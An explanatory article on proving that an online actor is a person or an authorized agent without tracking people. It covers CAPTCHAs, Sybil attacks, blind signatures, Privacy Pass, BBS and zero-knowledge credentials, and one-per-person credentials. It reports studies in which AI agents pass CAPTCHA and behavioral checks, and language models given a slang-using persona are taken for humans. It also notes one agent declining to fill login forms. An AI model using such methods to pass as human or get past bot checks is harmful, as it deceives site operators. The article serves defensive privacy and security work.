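# Proving that an online actor is a human or an authorized agent without tracking people

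## What a website needs to know, and why puzzles no longer tell it

Proof of personhood refers to methods for showing an online service that a real person is behind a request, ideally without showing which person. A newer, related problem is how to handle AI agents, programs that browse, book and buy on someone else's behalf. A shop that receives an order from an agent may want evidence that somebody authorized it. Both problems arise because a request gives a web server a network address and some details about the client (the browser or other program that sent it), but nothing certain about who or what is operating that client. Site operators long made do with guesses based on the address and with CAPTCHAs, puzzles designed to be easy for people and hard for programs.

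Neither works well any more. Sites could instead make every visitor identify themselves, but that would create a record of what each person reads, buys and says. Cryptography can prove one fact about a person and keep the rest hidden, so it matters which fact a site needs.

### Four facts

"Proving you are human" can mean any of these:

1. A person stands behind this client.
2. That person counts only once.
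3. This agent has authority from a principal, the person or organization for whom it acts.
4. This person's name is so-and-so.

A news site that wants to keep scrapers away from its articles needs to know only whether a visitor is human, not whether the same personQ visited yesterday. An online poll needs to know that each vote comes from a different person, because one person voting 400 times would spoil the result even if there were no bots, but it doesn't need the voters' names. When an agent buys a concert ticket, the seller needs to know that a principal authorized the purchase and up to what price. This grant of limited authority is called a delegation. The seller doesn't need to know whether anyone is at a keyboard, and usually nobody is. A bank does need to know who is opening an account, because the law requires it to identify its customers.

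Sites that mix these up ask for the wrong thing. A forum that requires a passport to stop comment spam collects names when it needs, at most, to count people. A poll protected only by a CAPTCHA checks too little, because it tests whether a voter is a person but not whether that person has already voted.

Even the first fact is weaker than it sounds. In *Clear Human Web*, Porcelli (2026) proposes that websites admit only clients for which a person vouches, but states that the proof does not show who is reading. The person may be at the screen or may have handed the client to a program, and the site cannot tell which. The proof shows only that a person has put something of their own behind the request.

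### Who can link the visits

Schemes for proving such facts have three roles. The issuer checks a fact about someone and signs a credential that states it. The holder, a person or that person's software, keeps the credential and shows it. The relying party is the website or service that asks for the proof and acts on it. The IETF, which writes many of the internet's technical standards, calls this party the verifier. With a driver's license, the three are the licensing office, the driver, and the bar that checks the driver's age.

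The bar also sees a name and a license number. If every bar in town kept a copy, the owners could together work out where the driver went that evening. Unlinkability prevents this by making it impossible to recognize two uses of a credential as coming from the same holder. It comes in three strengths, depending on who is comparing records.

- One relying party: a site cannot tell that two visits to it came from the same holder.
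- Several relying parties together: sites that pool their records cannot match a visit to one with a visit to another.
- Relying parties together with the issuer: even with everything the issuer recorded when it signed the credential, the group cannot match the visits to each other or to the person who enrolled.

Common sign-in methods do badly on this scale. An email address is the same on every site, so two sites can match their users by comparing lists. A "log in with" button is worse in one respect, because the company that provides the account takes part in each login and can record which sites a person uses without help from those sites. Collusion between sites and the issuer matters most when the issuer knows the holder's name, because they can then combine the holder's visits to different sites into a browsing history under that name.

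Not every use calls for all three, though someone reading an article can have them all. A poll has to recognize a second ballot from the same voter, so it must be able to link that voter's ballots at least until the poll ends, but it can still keep other sites and the issuer from connecting the vote to anything else. The bank learns the customer's name and can link everything the customer does there, but the office that issued the identity card doesn't need to learn which bank the customer chose.

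Unlinkability makes audiences harder to measure. Porcelli points out that a person who reads three sites appears once in each site's count, and nobody can work out the number of people from the combined total without linking the visits. Unlinkability also covers only what the credential reveals, so a network address or a cookie can still link two visits.

### One party posing as many

Counting each person only once is much harder than detecting that a person is present, because one party can pose as many, which is called a Sybil attack. *The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) established the standard result that, without a logically centralized authority, such attacks are always possible "except under extreme and unrealistic assumptions". The result concerned peer-to-peer networks, which protect data by storing copies on several computers. This protection fails if one computer is posing as several.

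The proof's model favors the defenders because every message arrives, nobody can jam the network, and encryption works. A participant can learn about strangers from a trusted agency, its own tests, or other participants' reports. Douceur removes the agency and examines the other two sources.

A participant can test for itself whether two strangers are distinct by setting a task that one of them could not do alone, such as solving two hard computational puzzles within a time limit. But each puzzle must be easy enough for the weakest honest participant, so an attacker with ρ times that participant's resources can pass as ρ different participants, rounded down. If the weakest honest participant has an old phone and the attacker has a thousand times its computing power, the attacker can get a thousand identities. This limit holds only if everyone takes the test at the same moment. If the tests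 happen one after another, the attacker can reuse the same machine for each and create any number of identities.

Having existing participants vouch for newcomers does not solve this problem. If a newcomer needs q participants to vouch for it, attackers who obtain q accepted identities can vouch for as many fictitious newcomers as they like. And if the honest participants do not coordinate when they run their tests, a single attacker with minimal resources can obtain as many identities as the number of honest participants divided by q, rounded down. With 10,000 honest participants and q set at 10, that is 1,000 identities.

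A system could escape these results only if its participants had nearly equal resources, its tests ran simultaneously across the whole system, and it required more vouchers than there are attackers. None of these conditions is realistic on the public web, where phones and data centers fetch the same pages. The results also explain the limits of proof-of-work, in which a site makes each client perform a heavy computation before serving it. *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026) describes the technique as a way to raise the cost of large-scale abuse. It can do that, but attackers can still do as much as their budgets allow, which may be tolerable for spam but makes the technique useless for protecting a vote.

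So a scheme that limits identities has to rely on something scarce, and usually on someone who controls it, though that party is not always obvious. Douceur notes that systems which identify computers by network address depend on ICANN, which coordinates the allocation of addresses, and that systems which use keys inside hardware depend on the company that provides the keys. Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, applied the same reasoning to the web in a June 2026 post, arguing that a limit per visitor is useless unless it is tied to something an attacker cannot easily duplicate, such as a phone number, a paid subscription or an account that took effort to maintain. These requirements make extra identities harder to get, but they do not limit everyone to one, since some people own two phones.

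Even an appointed authority needs a way to ensure that it gives each party only one identity. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* notes that Douceur provides no such method, and that in practice this takes a manual or in-person check, which may be slow and costly. Much of the disagreement about proof of personhood is over what to check (a face, an iris, a state document) and who should check it.

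### What the older checks still catch

A CAPTCHA is also a resource test, with human attention as the resource. Visitors take it one at a time, so Douceur's argument about timing applies, and one patient person can pose as many visitors by solving one CAPTCHA after another. A CAPTCHA therefore couldn't count people even if no program could solve it. The remaining question is whether CAPTCHAs and their successors can still detect that a visitor is human.

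Websites receive a lot of automated traffic. Thales' *Bad Bot Report* (2026) put bots at 53% of web traffic in 2025 and humans at 47%, with bots it classed as bad producing 40% of all traffic. *Bots make up 53% of web traffic, Thales report says* (Williams, 2026) puts the bot share a year earlier at 51%. Thales sells defenses against bots, and its percentages measure traffic rather than visitors, so one busy crawler can account for more traffic than thousands of readers. But Porcelli cites similar data from Cloudflare, which also sells bot protection, in which humans made 47% of requests for web pages. Plenty of automated traffic is welcome, including that from search engines, so the difficulty for a site is telling which traffic is which.

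In *Broken Gates*, Ousat, Turkmen and colleagues (2026) measured how well common checks stop seven commercial services that sell CAPTCHA solutions. They built seven web pages with login forms, protected them with different configurations of four widely used products, and kept the pages public for more than eight months before the final tests. They ran 100 trials for each service on each page it claimed to support. A trial counted as a pass if the product vendor's own verification system accepted the solution.

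All seven services passed Google's reCAPTCHA v2 every time, and the six that supported Cloudflare's Turnstile also scored 100%. Only two offered to solve hCaptcha; on its harder setting, one succeeded in 58% of trials and the other in all of them. Prices ran from $0.10 to $5 per thousand solutions. The services did worst on reCAPTCHA v3, where their average success rate was 23% and the best service reached 63%. reCAPTCHA v3 shows the visitor no puzzle. It scores each session between 0 and 1 using the visitor's behavior, browser and accumulated history, and by default a site accepts scores above 0.5. The check that best resisted the services therefore relies on watching people, which is awkward for anyone who hopes to avoid tracking.

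Ousat and colleagues also tested six ready-made AI agents that operate a browser, giving each 20 attempts at each defense. The results were very uneven. Manus passed nothing, while Perplexity's Comet declined to fill in the login forms at all, which the researchers attribute to a safety policy. In a further experiment, two agents got past reCAPTCHA v3 in at least 18 of 20 attempts under one of four test conditions and in none under the other three. These samples are small, but they show that a good score does not prove that a visitor is a person.

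Agents still fail at some puzzles. *HLL* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on ten kinds of interactive CAPTCHA in a simulated environment. On clean pages the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 90%, but only 55.5% when it had to click icons in a given order. It averaged 62% on harder variants of five of the puzzles. The largest drop came when the test also checked the trace of clicks and drags to see whether the agent had worked its way to the answer. On the eight kinds of puzzle scored both ways, Opus fell from 88% to 24%. The best model under this rule, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 45%.

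That leaves less room for defense than it might seem. The leading models in the test date from early 2026, and newer ones have since come out. A site that allows retries also loses much of its advantage, because an agent that succeeds on 45% of attempts gets through about 83% of the time with three independent tries. People have to pass these tests too, and Porcelli cites research that the puzzles have become harder for them. The puzzles already shut out some disabled visitors.

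People often can't tell a machine from a person by exchanging text messages with both. Jones and Bergen (2026) tested this in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, with 284 participants and 1,023 games. In each game, an interrogator messaged a person and a machine at the same time for up to five minutes, then said which was the person. Interrogators picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time when it was told to play an introverted young person who used slang and knew internet culture. Guessing would have given 50%. They picked GPT-4.5 without the persona 36% of the time and ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, 23% of the time, so they were not just choosing at random. In a later replication with 15-minute conversations, GPT-5 with the same persona reached 59%. Interrogators who knew more about language models, or used chatbots more often, did no better than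 the rest.

The interrogators were lay people with no reward for being right and no feedback between rounds. Jones and Bergen leave open whether experts, or anyone given practice, would do better. A moderator who has known a forum member for years also has more evidence than five minutes of chat can provide. But a website deciding whether to admit a new visitor has no such history, and usually has far less than five minutes.

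Better detection would also keep out the ticket-buying agent. Mozilla reports that sites block agents they might gladly admit because they cannot distinguish an agent working for one customer from software sent to abuse them. Many sites now ask visitors to provide an email address, log in through another account, or turn off their VPN (a service that hides the visitor's network address). Some technology companies have proposed that devices certify the software running on them. People who do the most to protect their privacy look most like bots and get the worst treatment. Visitors who comply hand over details that let sites connect their visits, which unlinkability against several relying parties would prevent.

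## How a credential can be shown without being traced

A digital signature is a number that only the owner of a secret key can compute but anyone can check with the matching public key. When an issuer signs a credential, the holder has to pass the signature to every relying party, which needs it to check the credential. The signature therefore identifies the credential wherever it is shown, as a serial number would. Bormann and Lehmann (2026), in *Enabling Anonymous Credentials for Digital Identity Wallets*, call signatures great for security but bad for privacy, because each is a "unique identifier".

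Hiding the other contents of a credential does little to prevent tracing. Many digital IDs, including mobile driver's licenses in the ISO mdoc format, let the holder disclose some attributes and withhold others. The issuer combines each attribute with a random number and computes a hash, a short fingerprint of the combined data. It then signs the list of hashes. To prove her age, a holder discloses only the age attribute and its random number, and the site checks that their hash is on the signed list.

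Suppose Mara uses such a license to show a news site and a forum that she is over 18. Neither site learns her name, but both receive the same list of hashes, signature and public key from her phone, so they can match her visits by comparing logs. Lehmann (2025), in *EU Digital Identity & Anonymous Credentials*, says this makes selective disclosure "useless". Frigo and shelat (2024), in *Anonymous Credentials from ECDSA*, add that even the expiration time can link a user's visits. The issuer can also look up Mara's name if the sites send it the signature.

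The issuer could give her many single-use copies, each with a different signature, which is called batch issuance. This stops the sites from matching her visits, but the issuer can still recognize every signature because it made them all. According to the technical framework for the EU's digital identity wallet, quoted in *libZK* (Frigo, shelat and colleagues, 2026), linkability by the issuer "cannot be fully eliminated" with formats of this kind. Two other methods do eliminate it. The issuer can sign something it cannot see, or the holder can prove that she has the signature without revealing it.

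### Signing a message unseen

David Chaum proposed the first method, the blind signature, in the early 1980s to make payments untraceable. It is easiest to follow using RSA signatures with small numbers.

The issuer's public key consists of a modulus, 3233, and a public exponent, 17. The issuer knows that the modulus is 61 × 53, which lets it calculate a private exponent, 2753. All results below are remainders after division by 3233. To sign a number, the issuer raises it to the power 2753. Anyone can check the signature by raising it to the power 17, which gives back the original number.

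1. Mara's software picks a random message, 65, which will be the token's serial number, and a secret blinding factor, 7.
2. It raises 7 to the 17th power, which leaves 2369, and multiplies this by 65. The result is the blinded message, 2034, which it sends to the issuer.
3. The issuer checks that Mara is entitled to a token, signs 2034 with its private exponent, and returns the blinded signature, 883.
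4. Her software divides out the 7. In this arithmetic that means multiplying by 462, because 7 × 462 is 3234, which leaves 1. The result is 588.
5. Mara gives a site the message 65 and the signature 588. The site raises 588 to the 17th power and gets 65, so the signature is valid.

The unblinding works because the private exponent undoes the public one. Signing turned the hidden 7 to the 17th power back into 7, so the returned value, 883, was 7 × 588 modulo 3233.

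The issuer has seen 2034 and 883, and the site has seen 65 and 588. Pooling their records doesn't let them link the token to Mara's request. Suppose another visitor shows message 1752 with signature 2, which is also a valid pair. This token fits the issuer's record of Mara's request equally well, because a blinding factor of 2058 would have turned 1752 into the same 2034. Some blinding factor connects every valid token to every request the issuer has signed, so even with unlimited computing power the issuer couldn't tell which request produced a given token.

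That second token also shows why real systems don't sign a bare serial number. Anyone can choose 2 as a signature, raise it to the 17th power, and get message 1752, which that signature fits, without asking the issuer. Real systems prevent this by hashing and padding the serial number before blinding it, so a message found by working backward almost never has the right form. They also use a modulus of at least 2,048 bits, which is far too large to factor with today's published methods.

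The issuer cannot see what it signs, so it cannot check the message for false statements. The signature's meaning has to come from the key instead, so any signature made with this key counts as one token. Mara can spend the token only once without being traced. If she showed 588 to both the news site and the forum, it would link her visits just as an ordinary signature would.

### Privacy Pass

Privacy Pass uses blind signatures to create single-use tokens for the web. The IETF published it in 2024 as RFCs 9576 to 9578. According to the IETF's *Privacy Pass Issuance Protocols*, a token proves only that a given server created it at some time in the past. What a site can learn from a token therefore depends on what the server checked before issuing it. Porcelli notes that existing issuers check for a solved puzzle or a genuine device, but never for a person.

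When Mara's browser requests a page, the site replies with a challenge that names the issuers it accepts. An attester, which may belong to the same company as the issuer, checks the required fact. The browser then sends the issuer a blinded message, unblinds the returned signature, and repeats its request to the site with the finished token attached. The site verifies the signature and looks up the serial number in its database of spent tokens. If the number is new, the site records it and serves the page.

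The cryptographer Matthew Green, writing on the blog Cryptography Engineering, calls Privacy Pass the most widely deployed anonymous credential standard in the world. Cloudflare helped write it as a way to avoid CAPTCHAs. Apple deploys it under the name Private Access Tokens and Google under the name Private State Tokens, and the Brave and Edge browsers use it too. Green says billions of people probably use it every day without knowing.

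The standard comes in two variants. One uses blind RSA signatures, much as in the example, and any site can check a token with the issuer's public key. The other replaces the signature with a code that the issuer computes from its secret key and a serial number hidden from it. These codes are much faster to make and check, but checking them requires the issuer's secret key, so this variant suits companies that accept the tokens they issue. The standard has no variant based on elliptic-curve blind signatures, which would seem to offer both speed and public checking. Green explains that this is because attackers can forge several of the older schemes by opening many signing sessions at once, and the repaired versions are slower than RSA.

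Blinding protects the token's contents, but an issuer and a site may be able to match their records in other ways, such as by timing. If the browser fetches each token at the moment of the visit, the site can require a token made for that session, which prevents hoarding. But the issuer then signs something seconds before the site receives a token, and the two can compare timestamps. Green considers this a particular concern where one company plays both roles, as Cloudflare does. Cloudflare handles hundreds of thousands of transactions per second, so picking out one is probably hard, though Green's quick analysis gave mixed results.

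Fetching tokens in advance prevents timing from linking a token's issue to its use, but it slightly weakens security. Porcelli notes that a stored token is not tied to any site, so a dishonest news site could take the token Mara just spent there and spend it again at the forum. The forum would count this as a visit made with Mara's token, but neither site would learn who she is.

An issuer could also sign each person's tokens with a different key. Each token would then reveal its owner, because it would verify only under the key assigned to that person. To prevent this, Mara's browser must use only the key that the issuer has published for everyone.

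A basic token shows only whether it is valid. The IETF draft *Issuance Protocols Public Metadata* (2026) adds information that the holder, attester, issuer and site can all see. This can state something like a country, but it divides holders into groups, and a token from a group of twelve people hides its holder much less well than one from a group of a million. With or without the added information, the holder has to keep going back to the issuer for more tokens.

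### Proving that one has a signature

The holder of a reusable credential has to keep its signature hidden, and so needs a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. The simplest useful example is Claus Schnorr's proof that someone knows a secret exponent.

This example uses remainders after division by 23. Mara's secret is 7, and her public value is the remainder of 2⁷, which is 13. With large numbers, nobody could work back from the public value to the secret. She picks a random number, 5, and sends the remainder of 2⁵, which is 9. The site replies with a random challenge, 3. She answers with 5 + 3 × 7 = 26, which she may reduce to 4 because the remainders of powers of 2 repeat every 11 steps. The site checks that 2⁴ and 9 × 13³ leave the same remainder, which is 16.

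Someone who doesn't know the secret could give the right answer only by guessing the challenge in advance. The site can't learn anything about the secret, 7, from the record of the exchange, because anyone could produce the same record by choosing the challenge 3 and the answer 4 first and then computing the matching first message, 9. The holder usually computes the challenge herself by hashing her first message, so she can send the site the whole proof at once.

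To make a credential out of this, the holder must prove that she knows a valid signature by a certain issuer. *SoK* (Bormann and Lehmann, 2026), a survey of anonymous credentials for identity wallets, divides the practical schemes into two families. One uses signatures designed to make such proofs easy, while the other applies a general-purpose proof system to the signatures that issuers already use.

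### Signatures made for the purpose

The best-known scheme in the first family is BBS, named after Boneh, Boyen and Shacham. The CFRG, the research group that prepares cryptographic specifications alongside the IETF, published the tenth revision of its BBS draft in January 2026. According to 2023 slides hosted by NIST, the core of that draft comes from a 2016 paper by Camenisch, Drijvers and Lehmann, so Lehmann helped develop the family of schemes she describes.

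BBS signs a list of attributes with a single signature. It uses points on an elliptic curve. Software can add these points together and multiply them by whole numbers, but nobody can feasibly recover the multiplier from the result. Each attribute has its own point, which the issuer multiplies by the attribute's value. The issuer then adds the results to a fixed point to get a point B. It uses its secret key x and a random number e to compute A = B / (x + e). The signature is the pair A and e.

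Mara never shows A. For each visit she picks a new random number r and sends two points:

- A′ = r · A
- B′ = r · (B − e · A)

Because (x + e) · A equals B, the second point is always x times the first. A site can check this without learning x by using the issuer's public key in an operation called a pairing. Mara adds a Schnorr-type proof that she knows r, e and the hidden attributes she used to compute B′. She openly sends the attributes she wants to disclose, and the proof ties them to the same signature.

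An example with small numbers shows why the site cannot recognize Mara. It treats the points as ordinary numbers and takes remainders after division by 101, which removes all the security but keeps the algebra. Suppose x is 10. Mara's credential has B = 30 and e = 5, so A = 2. With r = 7 she sends 14 and 39, and the site's check works because 10 × 14 leaves 39. On her next visit she picks r = 20 and sends 40 and 97. Another holder has B = 90, e = 20 and A = 3. If he picks r = 72, he sends 14 and 39, the same pair Mara sent on her first visit. Any holder can produce any such pair, so the pair does not reveal who sent it, even to the issuer, which knows every A and e it ever gave out.

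The disclosed attributes can still identify someone. If a proof discloses a postal code and a date of birth, only one resident may match both, however well the proof hides the signature.

BBS proofs are small and quick. Bormann and Lehmann give rough estimates of 1 kilobyte and 10 milliseconds in the simplest setting. To use them, governments must adopt a new kind of signature on curves that support pairings. The security chips in today's phones don't support those curves, which makes it harder to tie a credential to one phone (device binding).

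### Proofs over the signatures that issuers already use

Frigo and shelat, who work at Google, designed their scheme, Longfellow, to avoid both changes. It had circulated since late 2024 and appeared in *IACR Communications in Cryptology* in May 2026. Longfellow leaves the issuer's signature as it is. That signature usually uses ECDSA, the elliptic-curve standard that government systems and phone chips already support. Mara's phone checks the mdoc itself and sends the site a proof that the check succeeded, instead of sending the mdoc.

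In the 2024 version, the phone proves that all of these are true:

- the issuer's signature on the document is valid
- the disclosed attribute, such as "over 18", belongs to one of the hashes that the issuer signed
- the current time falls within the document's period of validity
- the phone key named in the document has signed data from the current session

The site sees the issuer's public key, the name and value of the disclosed attribute, the time, and the session data. The values that made Mara traceable when she showed the license directly stay hidden: the document, both signatures, and the phone's key.

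The scheme first expresses the check as a circuit, a long sequence of additions and multiplications that gives zero if the check passes. Proving every step directly would be slow, so the phone uses a method called sumcheck to reduce the calculation to a much shorter record. A verifier can test this record at random points, where a false claim would almost certainly fail. The record would reveal private data, so the phone sends only commitments to it, which fix the values without showing them. It then uses a second proof system, Ligero, to prove in zero knowledge that the hidden record would pass. With both methods, a proof about hashing one short block of data took 19 milliseconds on a Pixel 6 Pro, compared with 380 using Ligero alone.

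The phone took 1.17 seconds to produce a proof for a complete mdoc, and the same phone model took 0.68 seconds to check it. Earlier general-purpose systems that Frigo and shelat cite needed about a minute or more. The signatures are no longer the bottleneck, since a proof about two of them took only 0.12 seconds. Most of the computation goes into hashing the document, which can be up to 2,231 bytes long. With a compact 183-byte credential that Frigo and shelat designed for comparison, the phone needed 0.47 seconds. Porcelli reports that the published version takes less than a second on a phone, and Bormann and Lehmann estimate about 0.4 seconds, with a proof of roughly 300 kilobytes. A second is tolerable for an age check, but a browser could hardly produce a proof for every page.

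eid-privacy (2025), a blog on electronic identity, compared Longfellow with Microsoft's Crescent. Crescent prepares a large proof once per credential and re-randomizes it for each visit, which takes about a second. The preparation took 20 seconds for one common credential format and 140 seconds for a mobile driver's license, on a workstation rather than a phone. Crescent also needs 500 megabytes or more of parameters from a trusted setup, and anyone who secretly kept the random numbers used to generate those parameters could forge proofs. Longfellow needs neither the preparation nor a trusted setup. But eid-privacy found Crescent easier to extend, because Longfellow's published tools offered no easy way to write circuits for new formats or new kinds of statement.

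That difficulty matters for proving personhood because, according to Porcelli, the published Longfellow circuit always discloses at least one attribute. A site that only wants to know whether a visitor has a valid ID would therefore also learn that attribute. Lehmann (2026), in *EUDI Wallet & Anonymous Credentials*, argues that circuits are hard to secure, standardize and certify because they are complex. The security firm Trail of Bits has reviewed Longfellow's code, and Google has fixed the serious flaws the firm found, but a new circuit would need a new review.

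The two camps disagree mainly about how easily issuers can change their signing systems. Frigo and shelat say that government issuers are unwilling or unable to replace their signing hardware, although they base this on informal interviews. Lehmann replies that an issuer's signing system is essentially a secure server, far easier to update than millions of phones, so issuers can avoid ECDSA even if phones must use it for now. A wallet could start with Longfellow and accept BBS credentials once issuers offer them.

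They also disagree about quantum computers, which could one day break the elliptic-curve mathematics behind BBS. Longfellow's slides for a 2026 CFRG meeting call new elliptic-curve deployments "not responsible". Lehmann considers the danger less urgent for proving identity than for encryption. An attacker can record an encrypted message today and decrypt it years later, but can't forge a credential until a capable quantum computer exists. Bormann and Lehmann add that such a computer could forge new proofs under current schemes but could not trace old ones. Longfellow's proof system relies only on hash functions, but this is less of an advantage while issuers sign with ECDSA, which also uses elliptic curves. An attacker who could forge the issuer's signature would not need to forge a proof.

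### Counting without tracking

If no one can link a credential's uses to each other, sites can't detect some kinds of abuse. Green warns that a thief can copy a stolen credential to thousands of bots, and no site could tell that all the proofs come from the same credential. A poll also couldn't tell if Mara voted twice. Sites need an identifier that stays the same when a person returns to the same site but is different on other sites.

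The usual answer is a per-site pseudonym, often called a nullifier:

pseudonym = F(secret, site, epoch)

The secret is a number inside the holder's credential. The epoch is the fixed period for which the pseudonym stays the same, perhaps a day for a news site or the duration of a poll. F is a function whose output reveals nothing about the secret. The holder sends the pseudonym with a zero-knowledge proof that she computed it from the secret in a validly signed credential, so she cannot invent a second one.

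One way to build F uses exponents again. Suppose that hashing the news site's name together with "March" gives 2, and hashing the forum's name with "March" gives 3. Mara's secret is still 7, and the results are again remainders after division by 23. Her pseudonym is 2 to the 7th power, or 13, at the news site and 3 to the 7th power, or 2, at the forum. If she returns to the news site in March, her pseudonym is still 13. In April, hashing the news site's name with "April" gives 6, so her pseudonym there changes to 3. Anyone could try every possible secret with numbers this small, but with large ones the sites cannot tell whether their two pseudonyms share an exponent.

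Someone with a quantum computer could recover the exponent from a pseudonym stored under this construction, and then link old logs from different sites. The BBS proof does not have this weakness. A pseudonym built from a hash function inside a general-purpose proof would also avoid it, but would require a more complicated circuit.

The secret must also be hidden from the issuer. If the issuer knew Mara's 7, it could compute her pseudonym for every site and search the sites' logs for it. With BBS, the issuer can sign a number it cannot see, as in Chaum's scheme. Lehmann's 2025 talk lists separate drafts for this step and for pseudonyms, and an IACR *News item* (2025) describes a pseudonym module that plugs into a BBS credential. Hiding the secret is harder with existing mdocs, because the issuer knows everything it put into the document, and the one secret it doesn't know, the phone's private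 key, is locked inside a chip that only makes signatures.

If the formula left out the site, Mara would have the same pseudonym at the news site and the forum for the whole epoch, and the two sites could match her visits as easily as with an email address. Porcelli finds this problem in MoLE, a set of draft protocols for anonymous credentials in browsers, because MoLE derives its code from only a secret and the epoch. Such a code either identifies a person across sites or restricts that person to one site per epoch. The holder's software also has to take the site's name from the actual connection. Otherwise, the news site and the forum could agree to supply the same name and obtain the same code.

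Some sites need a limit greater than one. A forum might allow three posts a day without wanting to know which posts share an author. The holder can then add a counter:

code = F(secret, site, epoch, i), with i between 1 and k

Here k is the limit, and the holder proves that i lies in the permitted range without revealing it. If k is 3, Mara can produce three codes that look unrelated. A fourth post would have to reuse one of them, and the forum would reject it. *Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials Cryptography* (Yun and Wood, 2026) specifies a credential of this general type, which its holder can show up to a fixed number of times. No showing can be linked to another or to the issuing of the credential. Anonymous Credit Tokens, a related proposal, let the holder spend from a balance instead.

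An issuer could also hand out only k blind-signed tokens per epoch, but this limits only the total, because the issuer never sees where people spend them. Someone who reads 40 sites and spends a token at each needs 40 tokens, and could instead spend all 40 at one poll. A site-specific code allows one vote in the poll and still lets the person read every site. Both approaches assume that each person has only one credential. Porcelli shows that the limits add up when a site accepts several issuers, so a person enrolled with three issuers could cast three votes even if each issuer allowed only one.

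### One holder at two sites

In early March, Mara enrolls with an issuer under her own name and receives a BBS credential containing a secret that the issuer cannot see. On Monday she reads an article at the news site, which receives the pseudonym 13 and a valid proof. When she returns on Tuesday, the site recognizes 13 and doesn't count her as a new reader. That evening she writes something abusive on the forum, where her pseudonym is 2, and the moderators ban 2 until the end of March. She cannot get around the ban with a new email address, because her credential can produce no other pseudonym for the forum that month.

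Suppose the two sites pool their logs. One log has 13 and the other has 2, and the sites can't tell that these belong to the same person. If the issuer joins them, it can add only that Mara was one of the people who enrolled in early March. The forum's ban doesn't stop Mara from reading the news site, and it lapses in April, when the forum's code for her changes. If the forum wants longer bans, it has to choose a longer epoch, which also lets it link everything she posts there over a longer period.

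The same visits would leave different traces under the other methods. The table covers only what the credential reveals when the holder discloses no identifying attribute.

| Method | What one site can learn over several visits | What several sites can learn together | What sites can learn together with the issuer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary signed credential | Which visits are by the same holder | Which visits are by the same holder | The holder's name and all the visits |
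| Single-use blind-signed token | Nothing that links the visits | Nothing that links the visits | Nothing from the signature, but timing or a personal signing key can give the holder away |
| BBS proof | Nothing that links the visits | Nothing that links the visits | Nothing that links the visits to each other or to a name |
| Zero-knowledge proof over ECDSA | Nothing that links the visits | Nothing that links the visits | Nothing that links the visits to each other or to a name |
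| k-use credential with a code for each site | Nothing that links the visits, up to k per epoch | Nothing that links the visits | Nothing more, if the issuer doesn't know the secret |
| Per-site pseudonym | Which visits in an epoch are by the same holder | Nothing that links visits to different sites | Nothing more, if the issuer doesn't know the secret |
| Pseudonym that leaves out the site | Which visits in an epoch are by the same holder | Which visits in an epoch are by the same holder, across all the sites | The same, plus the holder's name if the issuer knows the secret |

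## The proposal for one anonymous credential per person

A per-site pseudonym limits Mara to one vote in a poll only if she has just one credential, and cryptography alone can't ensure that. When she enrolls, an issuer has to check that she doesn't already have one.

Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024) argued in *Personhood credentials* that the internet needs personhood credentials. These are anonymous credentials that show only that the holder is a person, and an issuer gives each person at most one. The paper's 32 authors came from OpenAI, Microsoft, MIT, Harvard and other organizations.

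### The case for a limit

The argument starts with the labor needed to run a false identity. People have long used false identities online to commit fraud and spread disinformation, but making them convincing took human work, which limited both their number and their quality. AI weakens that limit by making fakes more convincing and cheaper. A program can write as if from experience, appear on a video call and browse like an ordinary visitor. The price of any given AI capability keeps falling, and anyone can download capable models that no company monitors. The CAPTCHA and Turing-test results from 2026 support the claim that AI makes fakes more convincing.

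Adler and colleagues find the existing defenses inadequate. Detecting fakes gets harder as AI improves, and detectors of AI-generated content miss deception that contains none, such as a thousand AI-run accounts that only repost what real people wrote. Phone numbers and email addresses are too easy to collect in bulk.

A limit per person makes deception at scale hard again, even if each fake is convincing. In 2017, bots submitted nearly 18 million comments to the US communications regulator about its plan to repeal net neutrality. If each comment had required a pseudonym from a one-per-person credential, whoever ran the bots would have needed millions of people's credentials. Bans would also be harder to evade. Adler and colleagues accept that someone could still give an AI a verified dating profile and use it for a scam, but one profile can do less damage than hundreds. They also suggest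 that people could use their credentials to vouch for AI agents.

The argument is that AI systems could not get such credentials themselves because they can't pass as people offline or break modern cryptography. Co-author Tobin South said in MIT News' *3 Questions* that "AIs can't turn up at the DMV," the office that issues driver's licenses in many US states.

Adler and colleagues compare their proposal mainly with what they fear will happen without it. Institutions overwhelmed by fakes might demand legal identification, which would reduce privacy. Much of the case for the proposal rests on this forecast. Someone who expects sites to manage with a mix of payments, moderation and better detection has less reason to want a new credential.

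### The two requirements

The first requirement is a credential limit, under which the issuer "gives at most one credential to an eligible person". In the paper's fuller definition, the issuer only "aims to" do this. The issuer must be able to check effectively whether an applicant already has one of its credentials, and must use expiry dates or regular re-authentication to limit the use of stolen or transferred credentials.

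The other requirement is unlinkable pseudonymity. The holder deals with each service under a pseudonym specific to that service. The issuer cannot trace her activity, which is also "unlinkable across service providers, even if service providers and issuers collude". Three conditions follow:

- The issuer stores as little identifying information as it can.
- A service learns only that the holder has a valid credential or, if she agrees, that she hasn't yet used it there.
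- The issuer learns nothing when she uses it.

This demands unlinkability against several relying parties together, and against relying parties together with the issuer.

Without the limit, an attacker could collect 400 valid credentials and vote 400 times, and the privacy protections would hide that one person was responsible. But if different uses of a credential could be linked, it would make tracking people easier than an email address does. Mara can open a second email account to keep two parts of her life separate, but she could not get a second credential. A stricter limit therefore makes unlinkability more important for her.

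The two also conflict when Mara loses her phone. An issuer that kept no record of which credential was hers can't cancel it, and if it issues another, whoever finds the phone may have a working credential too. Adler and colleagues suggest backup codes, hardware tokens, or credentials that expire soon enough for her to wait for the next one.

### Who checks that a person is new

An issuer can rely on existing identity documents. This assumes that the state has given each person only one and that the issuer can spot forgeries. Electronic passports help because they contain signed data that a phone can read, whereas many US licenses can be checked remotely only through a photo or video, which AI can fake. The issuer does not have to be a government. It can record that an ID number has been used without recording which credential that person received. This approach excludes the roughly 850 million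 people who have no official ID.

Biometric enrollment compares an applicant's iris, palm or fingerprint with those of everyone already enrolled, as World does with irises. Almost everyone has at least one of these features. But the issuer must trust the sensor, and the applicant must trust the issuer with sensitive data. Outsiders can't easily confirm that a purpose-built scanner has no backdoor, while ordinary hardware may be easier to fool.

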